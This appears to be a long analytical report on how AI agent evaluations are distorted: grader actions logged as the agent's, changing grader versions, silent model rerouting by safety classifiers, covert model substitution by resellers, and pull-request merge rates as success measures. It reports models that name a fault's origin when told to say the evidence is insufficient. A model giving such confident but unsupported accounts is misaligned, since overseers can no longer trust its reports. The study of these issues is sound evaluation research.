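The number of actions per episode is the simplest measure to be distorted. The grader adds the reference solution's actions to the list only when it runs, and it ran on nearly all of Tool Calling's episodes but only about half of Generalist's. Suppose agents under both scaffolds take nine actions per episode and the reference solution always has four. The average recorded length would be about 13 actions for Tool Calling and 11 for Generalist, so Generalist would look more efficient even though its agents took the same number of actions.

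Actions that the agent did not take can also change measures that compare whole sequences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently an agent acts when it repeats a task. One of its metrics counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's action sequence into another's, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from one. Two runs of three actions each with nothing in common score 1 − 3/3 = 0. If the grader appends the same two actions to both, the score rises to 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, and the agent seems moderately consistent even though its own actions still have nothing in common. Rabanser and colleagues ran their tests on HAL's harness, but this doesn't make their results wrong, since the harness also logs the model's own calls.

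*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) examines individual actions, separating the steps that change TAU-bench's database from those that only read it. On airline tasks, each additional deviation in a step that changes the database cut the odds of success by up to 92%. This analysis depends on knowing who took each step. In the invented episode, the grader took the only step that changes the database.

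A language model asked to judge a trajectory has the same difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues give their judge the conversation history and actions, and ask it to flag violations such as a cancellation that the customer did not request or confirm. If the actions came from the affected list, the judge could blame the agent for an action the grader took. The error could also favour the agent. A judge that compared the 58 records without agent tool calls against the answer key would find every required action, and might conclude that the grader had wrongly failed the agent.

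Developers also use trajectories to train models. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent benchmarks should provide on-policy training data, meaning examples of the behaviour of the model being trained, as well as compare models. The affected lists are not entirely on-policy because they include the grader's actions. A model trained on them could learn to keep acting after it has handed the customer over. It would also learn the benchmark's answer key, so its later scores on the same tasks would be too high.

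Keeping only successful episodes, a common way to select training data, would make this worse. TAU-bench records a success only if the grader ran, so every successful episode on a task with reference actions to replay should contain a copy of them. Failed episodes cause a different problem for methods that discourage actions followed by a low reward. In the invented episode, cancelling the reservation was correct, but it appears in a list with a reward of zero.

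### Who wrote a logged line

Liu recommends labelling every recorded action with its source, which could be the agent, the simulated user or the grader. An agent log also has many other sources. Kirgis and colleagues sort a log's contents by whether the benchmark, the scaffold or the model produced them, and note that the instructions alone can come from all three. They also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, which is compatible with Liu's advice if the log attributes them to the grader.

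Many logs give each message a role, such as "user" or "assistant", as interfaces for chat models typically do. The role describes the message's place in the exchange with the model and does not always identify the writer. A "user" message need not come from a person. In TAU-bench it comes from the simulated user, and a log may also use "user" for a scaffold's automatic prompts to continue.

Tool results can inflate the count much more. If an interface has only the roles "user" and "assistant", software has to return each tool result in a "user" message. Suppose a person makes a request, the agent calls 12 tools one after another, and the person then asks a follow-up question. The log contains 14 "user" messages, but the person wrote only two of them, so an analyst who counted the labels would overstate human turns by a factor of seven. An interface with a separate role for tools would record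 two "user" messages for the same session.

The overcount grows with the number of tool calls, so it is worst for the agents that do most on their own. The agent in the example made six tool calls per human turn, but counting turns by label gives less than one. An analyst could easily conclude that people were closely supervising it. Counting only "user" messages that contain something other than tool results removes most of the error. Automatic prompts would still need their own label, because they look like ordinary text.

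### Which information locates a failure

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested how much logged information, including each actor's identity, helps find the step where a failure began. They generated 312 records of agents updating tickets, documents or orders, and planted a fault in 216 of them by having one of nine components choose a valid reference to the wrong item. Nothing looked wrong until a later step used the reference, the agent updated the wrong item and a final check failed. They then asked five language models to read the records and determine whether a fault had occurred and which step had introduced it.

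With the full record, all five models detected faults almost perfectly, but they identified the step where the fault originated in only 34% to 97% of cases. Zhu and Pu then kept only basic fields that map directly to the OpenTelemetry standard. Detection scores, which account for both missed faults and false alarms, stayed at or above 99.5%, but no model identified that step in more than 0.5% of cases. In 99% of their answers, the models blamed the later step that updated the wrong item. The selection of fields was deliberately narrow, so the result doesn't apply to every log in OpenTelemetry's format.

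Zhu and Pu also removed particular kinds of information from records with 144 of the faults. "Decision" is the reference a component chose, "mapping" is the information that links references to actual items, and "identity" includes the actor's name and role and the type of step.

| Information in the record | Origins found, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40–100% |
| Everything except decision | 0% |
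| Everything except mapping | 9–66% |
| Everything except tool inputs, results and other state | 81–100% |
| Decision, mapping, identity and final check | 86–100% |
| Decision, mapping and final check | 6–62% |
| Tool inputs, results and state, final check and error status | 0% |

Adding identity to a record that already had the decision, the mapping and the final check raised accuracy by 38 to 94 percentage points, depending on the model. This supports Liu's argument for labelling who acted. However, Zhu and Pu tested missing labels, while HAL's lists attribute actions to the wrong party. A wrong label could be more harmful than a missing one, because it leaves no gap for the reader to notice.

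The zero for records without the decision is partly due to the test's design. Zhu and Pu built the faults in pairs that differ only in where the wrong choice occurred, so removing the decision makes the two records in a pair identical. Even a perfect reader could be right about only half of them. The models did worse because they nearly always chose the later step, where the wrong reference took effect.

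The models also often named a fault's origin when the record was not enough to identify it. Zhu and Pu gave them detailed but identical records of faults with different origins, and told them to answer that the evidence was insufficient if they could not determine a single origin. Claude Opus 5 still named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. Telling the models to rule out other explanations first reduced the rate to 0% for Claude Opus 5 and 39% for GPT-5.5, but did not change it for the other two.

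Most of these records are artificial, and real failures appear to be harder to trace. The five models also tried to find the decisive step in 218 records of failures from three existing agent systems. They found it in 10% to 24% of cases with the full text, and in none when Zhu and Pu removed the content.

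## Model names and grader versions that change behind one label

A leaderboard row gives a named model's score on a named benchmark. Benchmark developers revise their graders, and providers sometimes answer a request with a different model or different settings, often while the names in the table stay the same. Readers who compare two rows usually assume that the same grader produced both scores and that the named model wrote all the answers, and these changes can make either assumption false.

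### Re-grading old trajectories on τ²-bench

τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, has telecom and banking tasks as well as airline and retail ones. Its developers provide a re-grading command, which is meant to keep old results comparable with new ones. Liu re-graded public trajectories under four versions of the software, varying the grading code and the task data separately to see which of them moved the scores.

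Release 1.0.1 corrected the grading of banking tasks. According to the changelog, banking scores from before and after the release were not comparable, and the correction was expected only to raise scores, with one possible exception. In the files that Liu re-graded, no pass became a fail, and all of the score changes came from the grading code. But the correction helped some models more than others. Among the 17 submissions on the official leaderboard, it reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

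Release 1.0.0 changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, but not the database or the airline policy. The changelog listed these fixes but did not warn that scores from before and after the release might not be comparable. Liu applied the new criteria to four older files with 800 attempts in total, and 77 verdicts flipped, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

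More verdicts changed than these net changes show, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If each file holds four attempts at every task, the 14 revised tasks account for 224 attempts, and the verdict changed on about a third of them.

### How the telecom scores collapsed

In telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, so part of the solution may depend on actions by the customer. τ²-bench has a solo mode as well, in which there is no simulated customer and the agent makes the customer's tool calls itself. Liu found that the re-grading command misreads some solo files, in the following steps:

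1. The command checks the agent's name in the file to find out whether the run was in solo mode, but it recognises only one name.
2. Four files came from a closely related solo agent, `llm_agent_solo_gt`. The command doesn't recognise this name, so it treats the files as ordinary conversations.
3. It builds a replay environment that lacks the customer's tools.
4. It replays the recorded actions. Every call to a customer tool returns a "not found" message and changes nothing.
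5. Release 1.0.1 had made replay lenient, so that old files could still get a score after a tool changed. The command therefore prints a warning for each failed call and continues.
6. The grader evaluates a final state without any of the customer's changes, and fails many attempts that had passed.

The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. A companion file from the solo agent that the command does recognise kept its original score, which shows that the name check caused the drops. The command raised no error, and someone who saw only the 17% would have no reason to doubt it. A volunteer has written a fix, but by early November 2026 the maintainers had neither merged it nor replied to Liu's report.

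### Why a correct fix also breaks comparability

The telecom scores were wrong. The banking fix made scores more accurate, but scores from before and after the fix aren't comparable, because a faulty grader rarely lowers every model's score equally.

Suppose two models each solve 30 of 100 tasks, but the old grader wrongly fails two of model A's solutions and eight of model B's. Their old scores are 28% and 22%, and the corrected grader gives both 30%. If a table compares A's old score with B's new one, B appears to lead by two points, although both models solved the same number of tasks. Mixing grader versions breaks the series, as changes in counting rules do in recorded crime figures.

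Re-grading every row solves this problem only if the agents would have behaved the same way under the new version. The documentation for the current version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark lists more than 75 task fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks. Some remove incorrect expected actions, which re-grading can handle. Others clarify ambiguous instructions. If the simulated customer followed the old instructions, re-grading the stored conversation can't determine what would have happened under the new ones.

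Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line tasks, revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, after which several previously unsolved tasks had nonzero pass rates. Its version numbers now indicate how to treat old results. When the first number changes, users must rerun the agents. When the second changes, they can re-grade stored attempts, and when the third changes, they can reuse the old scores. Version 4.0 required a rerun partly because it gave every task a time limit of eight hours. Re-grading a stored attempt can't show what an agent would have done with more time if an earlier limit cut it off.

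τ²-bench handled its banking fix well. Its developers announced the change, re-graded the submissions and published the scores before and after, which is how Liu could count the reversals. From release 2.0.0, the leaderboard has separate tabs for 1.x and 2.0 results and a warning that they are not comparable. Liu recommends that every score also name the version of the grader and task data that produced it.

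A benchmark's name can also cover versions by different developers. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of benchmark code, includes its own version of the banking tasks. This version gives agents different ways to search the bank's documents, and its documentation warns against comparing the results directly with the official leaderboard. On other tasks, GPT-5's scores in Inspect Evals were close to the official ones, at 58.0% against 62.5% on airline and 93.9% against 95.8% on telecom. Both differences are smaller than the standard error of the Inspect Evals result.

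### The model requested and the model that answered

OpenTelemetry's logging conventions define separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. `gen_ai.request.model` holds the exact name in the request, such as `gpt-4`, and `gen_ai.response.model` holds the exact name of the model that produced the response, such as `gpt-4-0613`. The name `gpt-4` is an alias that the provider can point to a newer version at any time, while `gpt-4-0613` refers to one dated release.

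Suppose a team tests an agent in February and again in July using the same model alias, and the provider moves the alias to a new model version in between. The request field is the same in both runs, and only the response field shows the change. If the team stored only the requested name, it could easily attribute any improvement to its own work on the scaffold.

The conventions require the requested model's name whenever it is available, but only recommend recording the name of the model that answered. They also suggest using the requested name in the title of each span, so a chart that groups calls by title will count them by the model requested. Software that decides at the start of a call whether to keep its record can use only the requested name, because no model has answered yet.

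### Safety checks that switch models

In February 2026, a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and posted part of the log on Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The model field of one response was `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`.

This is one person's report, but OpenAI's policy probably explains it. The company used automated classifiers to detect suspicious cybersecurity activity and warned that they might affect developers doing legitimate security work. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the company's plan to notify Codex users when these checks had rerouted them. Until then, users could easily miss the switch. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an April 2026 blog post, still tells users who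 suspect rerouting to send a test request and read the model field of the response.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that screen requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains how they affected independent tests. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, including its coding agent Claude Code, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event but didn't mark it in the answer's text, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus had done. Evaluators who called Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback model themselves.

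Two evaluators could therefore get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Suppose the classifiers flag 20 of 100 tasks, and Fable 5 solves 64 of the other 80. If Opus 4.8 solves 12 of the flagged tasks, the score is 76% in Claude Code but 64% through the API. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 would do on all 100 tasks. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 64% to 84%, by the same reasoning as the bounds for ungraded episodes.

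The API refusal is also easy to overlook. Anthropic explains in a developer guide that a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success, with "refusal" as the reason the response stopped. OpenAI's API returns an error with the code `cyber_policy` when the company has temporarily revoked access to a model. A harness that excludes failed requests but grades everything else would drop the blocked OpenAI tasks and score Claude's blocked tasks as zero. The comparison would favour the OpenAI model even if both providers had blocked the same tasks.

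The software vendor Hyrax (2026) advises developers to read the `usage.iterations` list in Claude responses because the top-level model field does not reliably identify the model behind each turn. If this is correct, a logging library that copies the top-level field could record the wrong model in OpenTelemetry's response field.

The fallback model has also changed. By August 2026, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to the newer Claude Opus 5, and an Anthropic help page lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for offensive cybersecurity. The apps now show a notice and label each response with the model that answered. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

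Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have a similar fallback. After a flagged request triggers a switch, Anthropic's model menu stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back. If the app requests whatever model the menu displays, the requested and answering models will match again from the next turn. An analyst who looks only for mismatches would then find the first switched turn and miss the later turns that the less capable model also answered.

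Fable 5 also briefly had a hidden safeguard. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that when users asked about certain topics, a classifier reduced the quality of the answers without any notice, API signal or log entry. By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had acknowledged that this was the wrong trade-off. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company described the topic as frontier language model development and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI research in its first days therefore can't tell from the log which answers, if any, were degraded.

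### The right model with different settings

A model's name can be correct even when the model's behaviour has changed. According to Anthropic's account, summarised by InfoQ (2025), three faults in the company's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, including 16% of those made in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another corrupted the output of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on certain servers, and the third affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

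Sonnet 4 still answered the requests that went to the wrong servers, so even an accurate record of which model answered would not have revealed the fault. Users saw different symptoms at different rates depending on the platform, and their reports did not point to a single cause.

In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code had a similar effect. The first lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. Anthropic announced that change in the app, but most users kept the new default. The second was meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning on every later turn. The third, an instruction to keep answers short, lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% in one of Anthropic's tests.

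The dates in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* show what "Opus 4.6 in Claude Code" meant under the default settings.

| Period in 2026 | Default effort | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | None |
| 4 to 25 March | Medium | None |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium | Lost reasoning in resumed sessions |
| 7 to 9 April | High | Lost reasoning in resumed sessions |
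| 10 to 15 April | High | None |
| 16 to 19 April | High | Instruction to keep answers short |
| From 20 April | High | None |

A study that compared Opus 4.6 users in February and late March would have compared two configurations of the product. The API was unaffected, so a benchmark that called the model directly would not have shown the problem. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce it at first either. To separate these periods, an analyst needs the date, effort setting and Claude Code version as well as the model name.

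### Services that resell access to models

The caller may also be using the model through a company that didn't make it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for a provider covertly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. A provider might do this to save money or because the requested model is overloaded.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official services are unavailable, which it calls shadow APIs. It found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers. The code typically kept the official model name and changed only the web address that received the requests, so a reader could not tell from the name alone that a reseller was involved. OpenTelemetry has a field for the server's address,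 which might reveal the reseller.

Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models at each of three services. They sent the same number of endpoints, 24 in all, a set of questions and used a program to find the model whose known answers were most similar. Eleven endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. At two of the services, the endpoint advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. When the team checked the method on six endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged endpoints that served the advertised model 3% of the time. False alarms at that rate would explain only about one of the 11 mismatches.

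Saving money does not explain all the mismatches. Four of the 11 endpoints matched a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, for example GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini. A reseller would have little reason to supply a better model than the customer paid for, so some of these matches may be misidentifications of closely related models. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as evidence of which model answered, but not as proof of that or of intent to deceive.

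The largest drop in accuracy occurred where the model matched the advertised one. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's official API and about 37% through each of the three services, although the program identified it correctly at all three. Each service agreed with the official API on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the questions. Such similar rates suggest a common cause, perhaps a difference in settings, but the tests don't show what it is. A study that used one of these services could therefore have reported the right model name but less than half the model's usual accuracy.

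Substitution is harder to detect if the provider does it for only some requests. Suppose the advertised model answers 80% of questions correctly and a cheaper one answers 40%. Using the cheaper model for a tenth of the requests lowers the expected score by four points, and the standard error on a 200-question test is almost three points.

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for such cases, which measures how improbable each response would be if the advertised model had written it. The test requires the model's own probabilities, so outsiders can use it on open models but generally not on Claude or GPT. It also has to tolerate the different settings that honest providers use for the same model, so the paper measures its false alarms on responses from 26 honest endpoints. Other tests, when they had to accept the same range of settings, could not detect 10% substitution from 200 requests.

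## Merged and closed pull requests as measures of coding agents

Outside benchmarks, no grader decides whether a coding agent has solved a task, so many researchers use public GitHub data to measure success. They treat the share of an agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) that developers merge as its success rate. In studies of the same dataset, GitHub's own agent, Copilot, trails its rival Devin by 11 percentage points or leads it by 6, depending on which pull requests the researchers counted.

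### The fields of a pull request

A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes GitHub's version as a combination of the proposed changes, a discussion and a merge button. Anyone with the right access can press the button to add the changes to the project, or close the request without merging it.

GitHub records when somebody opened a pull request in `created_at`, and a draft flag shows that its author does not yet consider it ready for review. `closed_at` and `merged_at` stay empty until somebody closes or merges it. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) describes how researchers turn these times into outcomes. A pull request counts as merged if `merged_at` has a value, as closed without merging if only `closed_at` does, and as open if neither does.

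None of these fields records why a pull request was closed. The values are the same whether a maintainer found a bug in the agent's code, a maintainer had already fixed the problem another way, or a script closed the pull request after a month of inactivity.

Several public trackers compute success rates from these fields. Albert Avetisian runs one of them, PRarena, which Willison (2025) describes in *aavetis/PRarena*. It searches GitHub every three hours for pull requests that it can attribute to an agent, then charts each agent's success rate, with one line for all the agent's requests and another for those labelled "Ready", GitHub's term for requests that are no longer drafts.

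Academic studies mostly use AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) uses a release with 932,791 pull requests. Most of the studies below use the 33,596 that have detailed records, which come from projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). The dataset has since grown to 7,685,281 pull requests up to March 2026, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026).

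A tracker first has to find the agents' pull requests. Copilot opens them from its own account. Claude Code generally uses the developer's account and by default adds the line "Generated with Claude Code", which developers can switch off. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, warn that such traces are incomplete, differ between agents and change quickly. Willison searched for Claude Code's line in October 2025 and found 146,000 requests. Another tracker, LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, lists only 17,009 in a snapshot with a similar number of requests from OpenAI's Codex. Starting its count in May rather than February can hardly explain an eightfold difference.

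### Which requests go into the denominator

Willison calculated the merge rate by dividing merged pull requests by all pull requests. LogicStar excludes open requests because they may still be under review or forgotten. Under this method, the agent in the code editor Cursor has a merge rate of 83.7%, ahead of Copilot's 77.4%. But a third of Cursor's requests were still open. Dividing LogicStar's counts of merged requests by all requests puts Cursor at 55.0% and Copilot at 62.5%.

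Studies of AIDev also count different subsets of its pull requests. Nachuma and Zibran included all 33,596 detailed requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers only closed requests with at least one human comment, from projects with at least 500 stars. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers only closed requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, from projects with permissive licences.

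| Study | Requests counted | Codex | Copilot | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachuma and Zibran | 33,596 | 82.6% | 43.0% | 53.8% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 9,799 | 71.0% | 58.7% | 53.6% |
| Pinna and colleagues | 7,156 | 77.9% | 68.0% | 61.6% |

Pinna and colleagues' filters kept 44% of Copilot's pull requests but 9% of Codex's, probably because developers merge most Codex requests without discussion. A filter that looks neutral can therefore select a typical sample of one agent's work and an unusual sample of another's.

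Excluding open pull requests can change which of two agents has the higher merge rate. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, counted 8,106 bug-fixing pull requests in the AIDev dataset. Developers had merged 42.9% of Devin's and 42.4% of Copilot's, but 21.8% of Copilot's were still open, compared with 3.0% of Devin's. Excluding open requests raises Copilot's merge rate to 54.2% and Devin's to only 44.3%. If developers merged every open request, Copilot's rate would reach 64.2% and Devin's 46.0%.

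### When each product opens a request

The denominator also depends on how much work happens before a pull request is opened. In June 2025, the Hacker News user lukehoban explained in *Tracking Copilot vs. Codex vs. Cursor vs. Devin PR Performance* that Codex users revised the agent's code privately and opened a request only when they wanted to share or merge it. If they gave up on the code, GitHub had no record of the attempt. Copilot opened a draft request as soon as somebody assigned it a task, so its failures were public.

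In the same comment, lukehoban disclosed working on coding agents at GitHub, whose product looked worse in the comparison. The explanation partly defends that product, but other sources support it. A Codex user in the thread wrote, "I don't make a codex PR if it's nonsense", and LogicStar warns its readers about the same difference between the two products.

Suppose developers give each agent 100 tasks and eventually merge 60 results from each. Copilot opens 100 pull requests, so its merge rate is 60%. Codex users discard 30 results privately and open 70 pull requests, so its merge rate is 86%. Willison's table had a gap of about this size, with Codex at 84.2% and Copilot at 61.5%. A difference in when pull requests are opened could therefore explain the real gap by itself, though the example doesn't prove that it does. An audit of the pull requests could not find the results that Codex users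 discarded before opening one.

Draft pull requests also have lower merge rates outside the comparison of agents. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026), a study of the nf-core collection of scientific software, found that developers closed 22.7% of drafts without merging them, compared with 6.2% of others.

Copilot's workflow has changed since lukehoban's comment. GitHub (2025) announced in October that developers could ask Copilot for changes by mentioning it in a comment on any pull request. Copilot would then open a new request to merge its changes into the original request's branch, a separate copy of the code, rather than directly into the project. One feature can therefore add several requests to Copilot's total. A merge of the new request is also weaker evidence than usual that the project accepted Copilot's code, because the project may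 still reject the original request.

The gap between the two agents is smaller in more recent figures. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a tracker with data up to June 2026, gives merge rates of 87.1% for Codex and 80.5% for Copilot. Product changes, better models and different counting rules could all have contributed to the smaller gap. The counting rules may matter a lot, since the merge rate for Google's agent Jules is 43.3% in Amplifying's data and 93.0% in LogicStar's.

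### Why developers rejected agents' requests

Peralta and colleagues examined why pull requests were recorded as merged or closed. They sampled 717 of their 9,799 requests, of which 353 were rejected and 364 merged. Two people independently read each request's comments, test results and code history, then discussed any disagreements. If they could not settle on a reason, they marked the reason as unknown.

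Only 126 of the 353 rejections (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) had workflow causes. These requests duplicated other work, had been superseded by it, had become inactive or were only tests. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason, often because somebody had closed the request without a comment. Counting every rejection as an agent failure would therefore be correct in between 36% and 69% of cases, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections were agent failures.

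Reviewers also contributed to 56 of the 364 merged requests in the sample (15.4%). In 28 of these, the agent revised its code after a reviewer's feedback, and in the other 28 a reviewer changed the code directly. The 56 included 29 of Copilot's 49 merged requests, 25 of Devin's 107 and one of Codex's 167. This doesn't necessarily mean that Codex's code needed less correction, because its users could correct it before opening a request.

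*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found much more revision among 475 merged pull requests from Claude Code. Of these, 214 (45.1%) changed between submission and merging, and 102 of those had revisions that fixed bugs. The study counted all changes, whereas Peralta and colleagues counted only those that involved a reviewer. People's pull requests needed revision almost as often (41.5%), so revision alone doesn't show that an agent's work was poor.

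### Devin and Codex after separating the causes

In Peralta and colleagues' data, developers rejected 46.4% of Devin's pull requests and 29.0% of Codex's. The paper does not report how much of this gap comes from failures by the agents, but its tables allow an estimate, made here by multiplying each agent's rejection rate by the share of its sampled rejections in each category. For Devin's clear failures, this is 0.464 × 37/153, or 11.2% of all its pull requests.

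| Share of all the agent's requests | Devin | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 46.4% | 29.0% |
| Rejected for a clear agent failure | 11.2% | 13.8% |
| Rejected for a workflow cause | 20.9% | 4.9% |
| Rejected for no visible reason | 14.2% | 10.2% |

Workflow causes account for 16 of the 17 percentage points between Devin's and Codex's rejection rates. If only clear failures count, Devin's failure rate is 11.2% and Codex's is 13.8%. If every unexplained rejection also counts as a failure, the rates are 25.5% for Devin and 24.1% for Codex. The 2.6-point difference in clear failures has a standard error of about two points, because it is estimated from 153 sampled rejections for Devin and 113 for Codex. These data therefore do not show which agent fails less often.

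Alam and colleagues' study supports the same conclusion. They read 326 bug-fix pull requests that developers or scripts had closed without merging, and found that project software had closed 27 of Devin's 50 for inactivity but none of Codex's 91. Failing tests were the reason for 50 of Codex's closures but only three of Devin's. Repeating the calculation with their figures gives a technical failure rate of about 12% of decided requests for both agents, counting failed tests, faulty fixes, and build or deployment errors. The two studies share a dataset, so this is only partly independent confirmation.

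The result depends on how an analyst interprets inactivity. A reviewer who thinks a fix is hopeless may stop replying, and a script closes the request weeks later. Some of Devin's workflow closures may therefore be unrecorded failures, and if most of them are, Codex is clearly ahead. But Peralta and colleagues suggest that Devin and Copilot worked more often in projects with strict testing and review, where requests have more opportunities to stall. On the current evidence about idle requests, the closed field probably has different error rates for Devin and Codex, which would make the misclassification differential.

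### Whose decision a merge records

A merge means that someone decided to put the code into a project, which a passed benchmark test doesn't require. Hua considers it the best public signal of whether a developer found the code good enough to keep. That argument is convincing when a maintainer reviews a stranger's work and has to live with the consequences, but the person who merges an agent's pull request is usually the person who submitted it.

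Yoshioka and colleagues found that submitters had merged 77.5% of the merged agent requests themselves, compared with 57.6% of the merged human ones. In Hua's sample of 2,019 requests from Claude Code users in 2026, 95% had been merged by their authors, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Small personal projects do not fully explain this lack of outside review. Amplifying found no human reviewer other than the author for 44.3% of 230 merged agent requests in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. That share was 12.5% for Cursor and 66.7% for Claude Code.

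The decision can also be very quick and need not involve a person. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests in AIDev's popular projects were merged within six minutes of being opened. The records do not show whether a person or an automated rule merged them.

Studies of human developers sometimes exclude pull requests that the same person submitted and merged. *On the Relationship Between the Developer's Perceptible Race and Ethnicity* (2021), which compared how projects treat different contributors, dropped them because they could bias the results. The same rule would remove about three quarters of the merged agent pull requests in Yoshioka and colleagues' data.

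A self-merge shows that the developer wanted the code. But the developer may have decided this while working with the agent, before the pull request existed, so the merge rate will be high for almost any agent. Hua tested how much the merge rate changes with a better model. From 12 June to 1 July 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared pull requests from 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension with those from 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

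Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also followed developers through five upgrades to newer Claude models, after which the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Hua concludes that benchmark gains did not lead to more finished work, and suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older models could already do.

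Another explanation is that the merge rate is too insensitive to show the improvement. Developers who upgraded were already merging about 95% of their requests within a week, which left little room for a rise. If the older model needed three private attempts at a task and the newer one needed only one, both would produce one merged request. Hua addresses part of this problem by also measuring the share merged within an hour, which started at about 75% and did not clearly change. The number of merged requests per week rose by an estimated 2.4% after upgrades, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%, so a moderate gain in output is possible. None of these measures includes time saved.

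Differences between developers and tasks can also produce a gap in merge rates between models. On seven days in July and August 2026, pull requests that named Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 percentage points higher than those that named the stronger Fable 5. When Hua compared requests from the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Pinna and colleagues found that developers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but 66.1% of new features, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will have an advantage that has little to do with its ability.

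### Whether merged code does its job

Even when a maintainer makes the decision, it may depend on things other than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied pull requests in which agents claimed to make software faster. It found that merging was associated with the agent's track record in the project and with how often the project had merged other agent requests, but found no association with the tests or measurements that came with the request. The researchers reran 30 merged changes, and nine gave no significant speed-up or made the software slower. They chose those 30 partly for how feasible they were to run, so the proportion may not hold for such merged changes in general.

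Merged agent requests also need repair somewhat more often than human ones. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 of them and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human requests in the same projects. The agent that wrote the original request also supplied 69.6% of the fixes. Each of these fixes is another pull request, so if developers merge it, the agent's merge count rises because its earlier work was faulty.

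A merged pull request may also do something other than fix the issue it mentions. *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* (2026) examined 536 reported issues with at least one linked merged pull request. For 60 of them (11%), none of the merged pull requests was a fix.

### Work that GitHub shows as unmerged

Accepted work can also appear as rejected, an error that long predates coding agents. *The promises and perils of mining GitHub* (Kalliamvakou et al., 2014) found that almost 40% of all pull requests did not appear as merged even though they had been. At that rate, a project that accepted every pull request would have a recorded merge rate of about 60%.

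A maintainer can copy a pull request's changes into the project separately (cherry-picking) and then close the request, which leaves `merged_at` empty even though the code is in the project. The 2021 study of how projects treat contributors classed such requests as not merged for this reason. An analyst using Nachuma and Zibran's rule would also class them as not merged.

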